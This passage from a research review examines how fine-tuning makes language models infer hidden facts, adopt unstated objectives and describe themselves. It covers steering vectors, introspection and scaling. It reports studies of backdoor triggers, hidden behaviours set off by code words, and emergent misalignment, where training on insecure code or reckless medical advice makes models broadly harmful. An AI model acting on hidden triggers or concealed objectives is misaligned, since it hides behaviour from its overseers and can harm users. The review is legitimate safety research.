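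Other results are harder to explain with Bayes' rule. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal number of ordinary replies to coding and everyday questions. This halved the left-leaning shift, to +.10, and nearly removed the right-leaning one, leaving −.02. But a left-winger and a right-winger would answer a coding question the same way, so these examples should hardly affect the odds between the broad and narrow hypotheses. The tone of the ordinary replies may have been evidence that the usual assistant was speaking, or the replies may simply have interfered with the training.

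Some evidence also counts against the argument from small changes. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how much the behaviour spread to others, such as home repairs. If a penalty on large weights favours broad lessons, a stronger penalty should make the behaviour spread more for a given amount of learning in the original field. Varying weight decay, a standard penalty of this kind, made little difference. This result is not decisive, since weight decay is only one way training might favour small changes.

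The prior also doesn't seem to depend only on what the pretraining text contains. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some copies measurably more harmful and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect switched repeatedly as pretraining went on. The copies also varied in their ability to name hidden cities and functions. Copies saved close together were trained on nearly the same text, so a prior that reflected only the text should change gradually.

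### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

Betley and colleagues call their explanation post hoc. It accounts for the 19th-century persona after the fact, but it doesn't predict the effect of training on a new dataset, and they doubt that a general theory will be easy to find. The difficulty is that nobody can write down how probable each possible character is under GPT-4.1's prior, so whichever lesson a model learns, one can say afterwards that the prior must have favoured it.

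The persona account is similarly flexible. Marks and colleagues discuss behaviour that seems out of character for anyone, such as a model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 is 8. They suggest that the model is trying to portray the assistant but doing it badly. This is reasonable, but it makes the account difficult to refute. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

Hunter and colleagues tested the persona account quantitatively. If models organise traits roughly as people do, correlations between human traits should predict the side effects of training. They predicted them only weakly (.32). Training a model to be cooperative, for example, made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. The side effects of the same training on other models were much better predictors (.71). The researchers call the persona account "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

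The average side effect of training on any other trait was also a better guide (.58). Much of the change was therefore unrelated to the trait being trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, this common drift moved the model back towards its state before assistant training. Drift can't explain a model's answer that there are 38 states, but it might explain a result from Graham and colleagues. GPT-4.1's score on a test for extreme right-wing views rose from .09 to .28 after training on either right-leaning or balanced economics. Extreme answers of this kind are not good evidence that a model has adopted an ideology.

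People are not good at predicting such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers who looked at a dataset correctly predicted a behaviour it would cause in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier model was correct in 86%.

It is easier to predict how much a known behaviour will spread. Mukherjee and colleagues found that across five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the rate of a behaviour in the field of training, p_in, and its rate in another field, p_out, roughly follow

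Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and α and β depend on the pair of fields. They fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. For flattery, the predictions typically explained 94% of the variation, and for unsafe advice 67%. To use the formula, however, a developer must already know which behaviour to measure and where to look for it. Someone who had trained a model on old bird names would first have to think of asking it about the telegraph.

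## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

Soon after *Connecting the Dots* came out in 2024, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in an online discussion that fine-tuning only adds a connection to a representation the model already has. For example, a language model can already answer questions about subtracting 176 from a number, so something inside it must be able to represent that operation, even if no pretraining text ever mentioned it. In his account, when the hidden function is x − 176, each training example strengthens the connection between this representation and the function's made-up name. The model can then define or invert the function because it could already do both when a user wrote "x − 176" in plain text. If the function has no name, the connection can start from the format of the prompt instead.

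A co-author of the study found this reasonable, but replied that the models learned to predict the training data much more reliably than they learned to verbalise the latent variable. If fine-tuning simply connected a name to a complete concept, the two abilities should improve together. An explanation therefore also has to account for the cases where models fail to verbalise the variable.

The authors guessed that a model learns a new embedding (the vector that represents a token when it enters the model) for each label. They doubted that the mechanism was quite that simple, because the models recognised a label even when a leading space changed how it divided into tokens, and could also give the right label for a value. They didn't test the idea, but suggested that researchers could do so by examining a model's internals.

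### One layer and one direction

Wang and colleagues could look inside their model, Gemma 3 12B, because Google has published its weights. Gemma represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through nearly 50 layers that each add something to it. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP block transforms each token's vector separately.

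The researchers trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLP blocks, either in every layer or in just one. For risky and safe choices, one layer did as well as all of them if it was between layers 20 and 30, and layer 22 was best. For hidden cities and functions, one layer did better. Models with adapters in every layer could answer almost no questions about what the label stood for, while a single adapter in an early layer gave good results for the function 3x + 2 (layer 2 was best) and one in the middle layers gave modest results for Tokyo (layer 15 was best). The researchers suspect that training adapters in every layer overfits the model to the training examples.

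They then recorded the vectors that the single-layer adapters added to the model's activations. For each task, they used the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about naval history. A rank-64 adapter could push each token in a different direction, so they compared the 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The absolute value was almost always close to 1, which means the adapter was adding multiples of a single vector in both texts.

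The comparison ignored the sign, so an adapter that pushed towards risk on some tokens and away from it on others would also have passed. The researchers therefore tested whether a constant push was enough. They extracted a direction from the vectors the adapter added, either by taking the first principal component (the direction along which the vectors vary most) or by scaling each vector to length 1 and averaging them. They set the strength to the adapter's average push in that direction and used the resulting steering vector in place of the adapter. On the function task, the steering vectors could match the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and were worse overall.

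Training a steering vector directly, without an adapter, worked better. For the risk task, the researchers added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and for the city and function tasks, only at the label's tokens. On all three tasks, the trained vectors did as well as LoRA or better. In the city task, this is almost literally the connection that Byrnes described, because the same vector is added to the model's activations whenever the label appears, while the model's weights stay unchanged.

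### Does the vector point to an existing concept?

Wang and colleagues propose much the same hypothesis as Byrnes, and describe it as "fuzzy". They suggest that training finds a vector that activates a concept the original model already uses for many purposes.

The safe-choice vector supports this hypothesis. The researchers multiplied it by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for each token, to find the highest-scoring tokens. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reducing or lessening in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, but also "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave fragments such as "teger" and "URI", which have no visible connection to Japan. That isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, because the model's later layers would have transformed the Tokyo vector a great deal before the model produced a word.

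A second comparison is harder to reconcile with this. If the label stands for London, the obvious guess at the right vector is the model's activations on "London" minus its activations on "City 12345". Adding this difference in an early layer also works, but the trained vectors had very little similarity to the obvious ones. In the function task, they resembled the obvious vector for their own function no more than they resembled those for other functions. Even two vectors trained for the same function from different random seeds were not very similar.

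Some of the difference may remain from the vectors' starting values, since each began as a random vector of length 1 and training had no reason to remove parts that the later layers ignore. Vectors that look different in layer 2 could also produce similar activations ten layers later, which could be tested by comparing the activations there. There is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't need to build new mechanisms, because adding one vector is enough. The evidence that this vector represents a concept the model already had is weaker.

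### How small can the change be?

Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the adapter to rank 1 in a single layer and trained steering vectors directly. The table gives the share of answers they classed as self-aware.

| Training task | Rank-32 adapters in all layers | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | One trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
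| Word game, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Word game, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Adapting a single layer is nearly enough, though the researchers reported only the best layer for each task, which makes the smaller adapters look slightly better. The smaller adapters do fall short on the word game, perhaps because steering a conversation over several turns is more complicated than picking a gamble.

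A rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so finding a single direction in it is expected. The more informative result is that adding the same vector works regardless of the prompt. The researchers trained the vectors in the last column only to make the target completions more likely, so the accurate self-descriptions were a by-product.

They also asked whether risk and insecure code share a general direction for self-awareness. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, one on each task, and compared three kinds of vector from each. The similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, mostly close to zero, so they concluded that the two representations are separate. Low similarity is weak evidence of separation, because Wang and colleagues' vectors for a single function would also count as unrelated by that standard. Removing the code direction from the risk vectors left their effect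 almost intact, but this was almost guaranteed, because even a vector with a similarity of −0.27 to the code direction keeps 96% of its length when that direction is removed.

Swapping the vectors between the two tasks is a better test. With a risk vector, the model described its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers, compared with 76% to 87% with a vector trained on code. Code vectors produced the expected answers about risk only about 10% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach the model something specific about risk or insecure code, which changes how it describes itself, rather than giving it a general ability to describe itself.

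### Why can a model act on what it cannot report?

A reply to Byrnes had, in effect, raised the question of why models can predict behaviour before they can describe it. Atkinson and colleagues found that a likely reason is where the model stores what it has learned. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose well on behalf of invented characters after 1,000 training steps, but could describe the characters' tastes accurately only after 3,000. To find where the model stored these tastes, they removed the adapters from one layer after another and noted when the choices and descriptions got worse. In the copy from later in training, this happened five or six layers closer to the input.

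They suggest that pretraining has already built the parts of a model that put things into words, and that these parts draw on information from a certain depth. Information that enters later would still be able to influence a choice between A and B, but not a report. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of the 14-billion-parameter version, which had never learned to report accurately when they trained all 40. Its reports became markedly better. Why training moves the information to earlier layers in the larger model remains unexplained.

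The same idea might explain why Wang and colleagues got poor results from training every layer on cities and functions. When the late layers are trained too, they can learn to produce the right distances without the model ever connecting the label to Tokyo. An adapter confined to layer 15 can't take this shortcut. This could be the overfitting that Wang and colleagues suspected, although neither team tried the other's tasks.

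Triggers cause a different kind of failure. Wang and colleagues trained a model to gamble only after a trigger. It followed this rule almost perfectly but did poorly when asked whether it had a trigger. This happened whether they used adapters in every layer, an adapter in one layer or a steering vector.

It is surprising that a steering vector could produce this behaviour, because the researchers added it whether or not the trigger was present. They think the vector changes what the last token picks up from the rest of the prompt through attention. If the trigger is present, the last token attends to it and picks up something that happens to favour risk. In a preliminary test, they restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what each token attends to, and the trigger stopped working. If they are right, the vector is more like an instruction to look for something than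 a concept of risk. It need not represent the fact that the model has a trigger, so the model may have no such information to use when describing itself. Producing a behaviour with a single vector therefore isn't enough to show that the vector represents a concept.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, see a more general obstacle. They assume that a learned behaviour corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, but see no reason for that direction to be active when someone asks the model about itself. They think the model's earlier training as an assistant is more likely to produce a stock answer about being helpful and harmless. They studied seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French after a certain code word, and an eighth without one. By default, the models mostly failed to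 mention their hidden behaviours.

To estimate the direction for each model, the researchers measured its average activations just before it began to reply, and subtracted the average for ordinary prompts from the average for its training prompts. They then trained a second adapter to keep the activations close to this direction while the model answered general questions about itself. After this training, the eight models gave at least one correct description in five attempts for an average of 66% of the questions. When they substituted a random direction, the correct descriptions disappeared.

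The direction might reflect only the subject of the training prompts, in which case the adapter would be describing the dataset rather than the model. To check this, the researchers applied the method to copies of the French-speaking model from different points in its training. Before the model had properly learned the behaviour, at most 8% of questions produced a correct description. Afterwards, more than half did, although the training data were the same. The method is still unreliable, since 29% of all answers described behaviour the model didn't have. But these results support the view that a model can hold information about its own behaviour that it doesn't use when describing itself.

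### A theory of association

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how such connections form and why models also form false ones. They first fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The training data gave a city for every person but a language for only a fifth of them, and the models had to supply the language for the rest. In some versions of the data, the pairings matched reality, so people in Paris spoke French. In others, the pairings were arbitrary; for example, each country was assigned a programming language.

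The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. The right answer's average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairings and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary ones. Guessing at random among answers of the right type would give an average of 2, so some of the arbitrary associations were strong and others were very weak. Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 7B learned to link countries to programming languages (0.19 and 0.15), but Qwen2 7B did not (3.63). The results show that a model can learn an arbitrary association from a few examples, but learns more easily when the association agrees with its pretraining.

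The theory concerns a much simpler model, with one attention layer and no MLP blocks. Given a subject s, such as Raul, and a relation r, such as "speaks", it scores each possible answer a as

score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

In one version, W is the product of two matrices that training adjusts separately, as in a real transformer, while in the other, training adjusts W directly. Both versions can represent the same things. In a simulation with 80 subjects, both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the product version gave the right answers that were missing from the data.

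The main theorem explains the difference. As training continues, gradient descent pushes each version towards the smallest W that gets every training example right by a fixed margin, but the two versions measure size differently. Training W directly minimises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Training W as a product minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to be lower when the columns are similar to one another.

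A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that five people live in Paris, and the training data state that the first speaks French but say nothing about the others' language. Simplifying a little, the relevant part of W has one column for each person:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x | x | x | x |

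The training data don't determine x. The direct version minimizes the sum of squares, which is lowest at x = 0, so it learns nothing about the other four. The product version minimizes the nuclear norm, √(6 + 4x² + 4|1 − x|), which is about 3.16 at x = 0 but 3 at x = ½. It therefore gives "French" a positive score for people whose language was not in the training data.

In general, Huang and colleagues prove that the product version scores the right missing answer above every wrong one by at least

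min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where, for each city, m_train is the number of people whose language the data give and m_test the number whose language is missing. In the example, this is √(1/4), or ½. For the direct version, the right language beats the wrong ones by exactly 0. The formula depends on how often the two facts occur together and not on whether one causes the other. The same process that lets a model conclude that Raul speaks French would also let it conclude, without any basis, that he codes in Java.

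The proof needs strong assumptions. Attention must give the subject and the relation the same fixed weight, the groups must be of equal size, and each fact must go with exactly one implication. Training must take very small steps and reach a low loss. For the product version, the theorem shows only that training heads towards a point that meets the standard conditions for an optimum but may not be the best solution. When the researchers allowed attention to change during training, they could prove that the direct version still fails, but not that the product version succeeds.

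The theory also doesn't directly cover hidden cities. Its training data state the implication for some subjects, but no example in the city task names a hidden city. Pretraining might supply the missing link. A model already knows the distances to Paris and the food there, so a preference for similar columns could fill in the food for a label that shares the distances. LoRA, like the model in the theory, trains a product of two matrices, so it may have a similar bias. Huang and colleagues don't prove either step. If both hold, the theory would describe how Byrnes's connection forms. It would also explain odd side effects, such as right-leaning economics making GPT-4.1 more likely to choose "starboard".

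### Introspection, or one concept with two outputs?

If a single vector makes a model both take risks and call itself risk-seeking, is the model introspecting? In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That influence must run inside the model, not through the model reading its own output, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. In Lindsey's example, researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because that word has become likely, which would fail the last condition.

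The second condition is hard to test after ordinary fine-tuning, because training may have changed the model's choices and its self-description separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, compare such a model to a person who has read that people rely on the availability heuristic, and so correctly says "I used the availability heuristic" without having noticed using it. They worry that such stored self-knowledge will fail in unfamiliar situations, where a report that depended on the state it describes might still be right.

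In the steering-vector experiments, the only change to the model is one vector, and without it the model would neither make the risky choices nor describe itself in the new way. In that sense, the self-description does depend on the model's internal state. But a vector that makes risk-related words and actions more likely would produce both effects even if the model didn't represent its own state, much as in the example of "love". So the results plausibly meet Lindsey's first three conditions but give no evidence for the fourth.

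Lindsey tries to test the fourth in his own experiments. He adds a vector for some concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asks them whether they detect an injected thought. Correctly answering "yes" seems to require more than putting the injected concept into words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings.

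*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injected vector and naming the concept it represents depend on largely different parts of the model. Naming can be a simple readout, as when a model with a "bread" vector added to its later layers unsurprisingly says "bread". When a model calls itself risk-seeking after a risk vector is added, this is much closer to naming the concept than to detecting the injection.

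Even when models correctly detect an injection, they may be responding to something unusual in general rather than to a change in their own activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, even after the researchers had told them to distinguish the two.

Results from Kocielnik and colleagues also cast doubt on the simpler explanation, that one concept produces both outputs. In four models not fine-tuned on risk, the vectors that changed questionnaire answers were nearly at right angles to those that changed play in gambling games. When everything one set shared with the other was removed, it kept between 92% and 102% of its effect. Vectors made from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" did change both, but mostly because of cues about quantity, such as turning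 over as many cards as possible. With those and similar cues removed, only 32% of their effect on play remained.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen an initially weak connection between words and actions. That could be true of LoRA, but Wang and colleagues' trained vectors don't change the model's weights, so the connection must have existed already, at least in Gemma 3 12B. The gambling games may have been too narrow to reveal it.

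Atkinson and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's report and its behaviour can share a cause. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character's choices. In each pair, the adapter built on the 3,000-step copy of their model reported its preferences accurately, and the one built on the 1,000-step copy did not. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, both relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The overall similarity between the pattern of contributions to choosing and the pattern for reporting averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

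They confirmed this by switching off most of an adapter. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for one task also produced much of the adapter's effect on the other, and recovering a given share of that effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts than in the other models. But every accurate model started from the later copy, so some of the difference might come from longer training rather than accuracy.

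The similarity scores also overlap too much to classify any single model. Some accurate models had low scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately, but through a process unrelated to the one that makes its choices.

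## Does the ability grow with model size?

In the 2023 talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Owain Evans treated it as an open question whether larger language models are better at inferring hidden facts and objectives. Early results from his group suggested that size had only modest effects. Larger models do better on most tests, so they may also be better at this kind of inference. If they are, deleting dangerous facts from training data will protect less as models grow.

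In those results, the training data stated the facts outright. Larger models were better at imitating invented chatbots, such as the one that answers in German, when the prompt described them. After the researchers roughly adjusted for this, performance after fine-tuning hardly improved with size. In another test, models had to work back from an invented celebrity's description to the name. Models with 330 million to 175 billion weights gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

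### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Connecting the Dots* compares two models on inferring facts that the data only imply. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on four of their five tasks, using the same data and settings as for GPT-3.5. They left out the functions task because fine-tuning GPT-4 was expensive. GPT-4 did better on all four. (One appendix swaps the two models' names, but the rest of the study is clear about which did better.)

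| Task | Runs (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | GPT-4 on the trained task | GPT-4 on questions about the hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 10, 5 | Average error of about 180 km instead of 280 km | Much better |
| Coins | 24, 8 | No better | Better at telling biased coins from fair ones, no better at stating the bias |
| Parity Learning | 10, 5 | No better | Better |
| Mixture of Functions | 20, 10 | No better | Better |

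In the city task, GPT-4 may have answered more questions correctly than GPT-3.5 only because it had learned the distances better. In the other tasks, GPT-4 predicted flips, sums and outputs no more accurately than GPT-3.5, so it must have been better at using what it had learned to answer the questions.

GPT-4 might have inferred the hidden facts more fully than GPT-3.5, or it might have been better at using what both models had inferred. Deciding whether to bet 25 or 75 on a coin takes some reasoning even for someone who knows the bias, and the researchers think better general reasoning probably explains part of GPT-4's lead on the coin questions. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 also learned more than GPT-3.5 from examples in its prompt. Adjusting for this difference, as Evans's group did with stated facts, could therefore shrink GPT-4's advantage.

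The coin results also come from too few runs to establish much. The researchers correctly classified all 8 GPT-4 models by whether each was trained on a 70% or an 80% coin, compared with 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. If the true success rate were 92% for both, they would still classify all 8 GPT-4 models correctly about half the time.

When asked to choose between the two biases, GPT-4 preferred "80" for both kinds of coin, as GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 may still have described its own predictions better than GPT-3.5 did. When the researchers rescored the answers against the exaggerated biases the models had learned, GPT-4's score for writing the probability into a program rose, unlike GPT-3.5's. They call the rescoring inconclusive.

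The scoring method could also have made GPT-4 look better than it was. GPT-3.5 often gave invalid answers to the parity questions, while GPT-4 rarely did. The overall comparison counted only valid answers, so GPT-4's lead there isn't only due to following the answer format better. In Mixture of Functions, the researchers compared the fine-tuned models' answers about the number of functions with those of the original models. The original GPT-4 gave the right answer a much lower probability than the original GPT-3.5 did, so the same score after fine-tuning would look like a bigger gain for GPT-4.

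Even if GPT-4 clearly did better than GPT-3.5, that would not show that size was the reason. OpenAI had not told the researchers how the two models differed in architecture or whether its service fine-tuned them in the same way. The researchers chose the training settings using only GPT-3.5, which, if anything, probably put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. They were also comparing only two pretrained models, which differed in much besides size, and fine-tuning more copies of each would not change that. They conclude only that the ability "may improve with scale".

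### Two sizes of Llama 3

The same study includes a cleaner comparison, but its result was less clear. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3 on the parity task. They ran each ten times, with 384,000 examples per run, twelve times as many as they used for the GPT models.

The smaller model was better at stating a variable's value when asked directly, but the larger one was better at using the value, for example to work out which of two words a program would print. So even within one model family, a larger model can be worse at stating a hidden fact. The larger model may have been better at following the programs without having learned the values any better. The reported learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) was also the same for both sizes, and it may have suited one better than the other.

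No published study appears to have run the hidden-city, coin or function tasks on several sizes of one model family. Wang and colleagues re-ran the city and function tasks, but only on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

The evidence on size is better for learning from the prompt than for learning from fine-tuning. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that, among open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 series, the rate of inferring a hidden context from sparse feedback rose with the number of weights, approximately following a power law. But GPT-3.5 could learn the cities and coins tasks from fine-tuning and not from its prompt, so the two kinds of learning may not improve together.

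### Reporting an objective

Size made almost no difference in the experiment with Macbeth and the other invented characters. The weights that GPT-4o reported correlated with the ones it used at .54, compared with .50 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The 95% intervals given by Plunkett and colleagues, .47 to .62 and .42 to .59, mostly overlap, but they are wide enough that the larger model could still have a modest advantage. The two models had learned to choose about equally well, so better learning by GPT-4o-mini does not explain why its correlation was nearly as high.

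Much smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, can report a preference for risk. Bozoukov and colleagues got their highest score with Gemma 2 9B, the smallest model they used, but they gave each model a different task, so the scores don't show how size affects the ability.

The risk results are probably so good because the objective is easy to infer. A larger model cannot improve on a score of 100%, so the task could not show an effect of size.

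Neither explanation works for Macbeth's weights, which take dozens of choices to pin down and which both models reported imperfectly. Reporting a preference may depend less on a model's size than on how its training went. Experiments with Qwen3 support this. When Atkinson and colleagues trained every layer of two models, only the larger one learned to report accurately. But the smaller one improved markedly when they trained only its earlier layers, so it had the capacity to do better.

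Training length also matters, since even the larger Qwen3 model's reports became accurate only late in training. Plunkett and colleagues trained both of their models on the same 5,000 choices and tested them once, so they could have missed a difference that appears only with more training.

### Acting on an objective

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared adoption across model sizes in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and tested whether the models became harmful in general. They also trained a copy of each model on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecurity from any damage that fine-tuning does by itself.

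They then gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best behaved. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy in each of two runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and "Instruct" marks a version its developer trained to follow instructions.

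| Model | Weights (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.07 | no data |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
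| GPT-OSS | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |

Only GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 became significantly more harmful in both runs. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and the effect was .67. Schreiber and Goldstein say that models above 200 billion weights drive this correlation, and suggest a threshold below which the effect is unreliable. They used an outside estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its size.

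The evidence within families is mixed. The effect grows with size in Qwen3, but in Llama it does so only among the base models, which have had no instruction training. In one run, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 Instruct behaved slightly better after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, yet the effect was about twice as large in the one that is not a base model. Training after pretraining can evidently matter as much as a large difference in size.

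A model's starting score did not predict the gap between its two copies (r = −.15). So the larger models' better starting behavior, which left them more room to get worse, is unlikely to explain the trend.

Training on reckless medical advice gave a stronger correlation with size (.90), and all 12 models became more harmful. But many of the test sentences are about safety and harm, which is close to what the medical data taught, so the result may partly show that larger models learned the trained behaviour better. Untruthfulness, which is further from the training data, had a correlation of .72 with size, although only 7 of the 12 models became less truthful.

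Schreiber and Goldstein summarise other studies whose results also depend on the data. Chua and colleagues found harmful behaviour in about 42% of answers from Qwen3 32B after training on medical advice, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model showed no harmful behaviour after training on insecure code. Dickson and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones tended to be less affected, but the trend was not statistically significant.

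Fine-tuning on Graham and colleagues' economics answers shifted GPT-4.1's politics much more than it shifted the smaller Gemma 3 12B's, which also fits a size effect. But this comparison has the same weaknesses as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two models come from different companies.

If there is a size threshold for adoption, it doesn't seem to apply to verbalisation. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model described its own code as insecure in 82% of their tests, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that models of about that size seldom became harmful in general. Becoming harmful in general requires a model to extend a feature of its code to unrelated subjects, while describing the code may only require noticing that feature. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups used different models and data.

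### What else changes with size

On average, Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned 93% of the coding task at the last point before they became measurably more harmful. Every open model trained for the same 43 steps. The smaller models may have lacked the capacity to generalise in this way, or may just have needed more training.

The learning rate also varied, because the researchers set it separately for each open model using rules of thumb. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the gap between its insecure and secure copies fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model still learned almost all of the coding task. That drop is larger than the whole effect in Qwen3 235B.

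Fine-tuning differs between model sizes even when the adapters have the same rank. Doubling a model's width doubles the number of trainable parameters in its adapters but quadruples the number of entries in the matrices they modify. In Bozoukov and colleagues' experiments, larger adapters improved the reports in the word game but not those about risk.

Chance can matter as much as any of these factors. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly more harmful in one run but not in the other. The random seed also determined which models learned the rule in Betley and colleagues' experiment with presidents. Yang and Park's small models generalised very differently after fine-tuning, although they were all the same size. If a study compares only one smaller and one larger model, a difference between them could easily be due to chance rather than size.

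Larger models also tend to have stronger pretraining and more elaborate training as assistants, which can complicate an apparently clear trend with size. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading their own answers and those of other models. Models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain when reading their own text, but those with about 70 billion were more certain by 0.1 to 0.4 nats. This implicit recognition of their own text grew steadily across four size classes. But OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed essentially none before its training as an assistant and acquired it during that training. Recognising one's own text is a different ability from inferring a hidden fact, but differences in training could complicate any comparison between finished models in the same way.

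The right way to measure model size isn't obvious. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that accuracy at comparing the strength of concepts injected into a model's activations rose from about 85% to 90% to 95% across three Gemma 4 models. The largest has 26 billion weights but uses only 4 billion of them for each token, about as many as the middle model. Schreiber and Goldstein count all of a model's weights in such cases, and counting them differently could change their correlation.

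A trend across families can also disappear when more sizes from each family are tested. Earlier researchers had reported that models' awareness of being tested follows a power law in size, but they had tested only one or two sizes from most families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covers 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and reports no simple law that holds for all of them. The depth at which models represented this awareness also changed with size. If the same is true of learned preferences, training the first 20 layers might put the preferences at the right depth for one model to report them but at the wrong depth in another.

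### Old models

The most capable model with published results on hidden coins and cities is a June 2023 version of GPT-4, several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4's failure to say whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time is therefore weak evidence that current models would fail too. Research on objectives is more recent but also lags behind the strongest models, because outside researchers can use only open models and those that companies let them fine-tune. GPT-4o was the only closed model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, and they explain that Anthropic and Google did not offer a way to fine-tune their frontier models.

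## Is inferring a hidden fact the same ability as taking on an unstated objective?

Inferring a hidden fact and taking on an unstated objective could be the same ability in several senses. They might pose the same statistical problem, fine-tuning might make the same kind of change inside a model in both cases, or the models and training methods that succeed at one might tend to succeed at the other. One of these can be true without the others. For example, recognising people by face and by voice are similar statistical problems, but brain damage can take away one ability and leave the other.

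### The same statistical problem

Statistically, inferring an objective from choices is the same problem as inferring a fact from observations, because Bayes' rule applies whether the hidden variable z is a preference or a city.

This is a weak sense of "same", since medical diagnosis and weather forecasting also fit the description. The description leaves out taking on the objective. A learner can use Bayes' rule to infer that Macbeth likes high ceilings, but that inference gives the learner no reason to like them too.

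That step disappears if z describes the assistant itself, because a language model answers by predicting what the assistant would write next. If it has inferred that the assistant likes to gamble, it will predict that the assistant takes the gamble. So inferring an objective can amount to taking it on, as long as the objective belongs to the assistant.

### Facts, preferences and whom they belong to

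Researchers usually compare inferring a hidden city with acquiring a taste for risk. These cases differ both in what the model learns (a fact or a preference) and in whom or what it concerns (a named entity or the assistant itself). Either difference could explain a gap in results, so the table sorts the main experiments by both.

| | Belongs to something with a name | Has no name | Belongs to the assistant itself |
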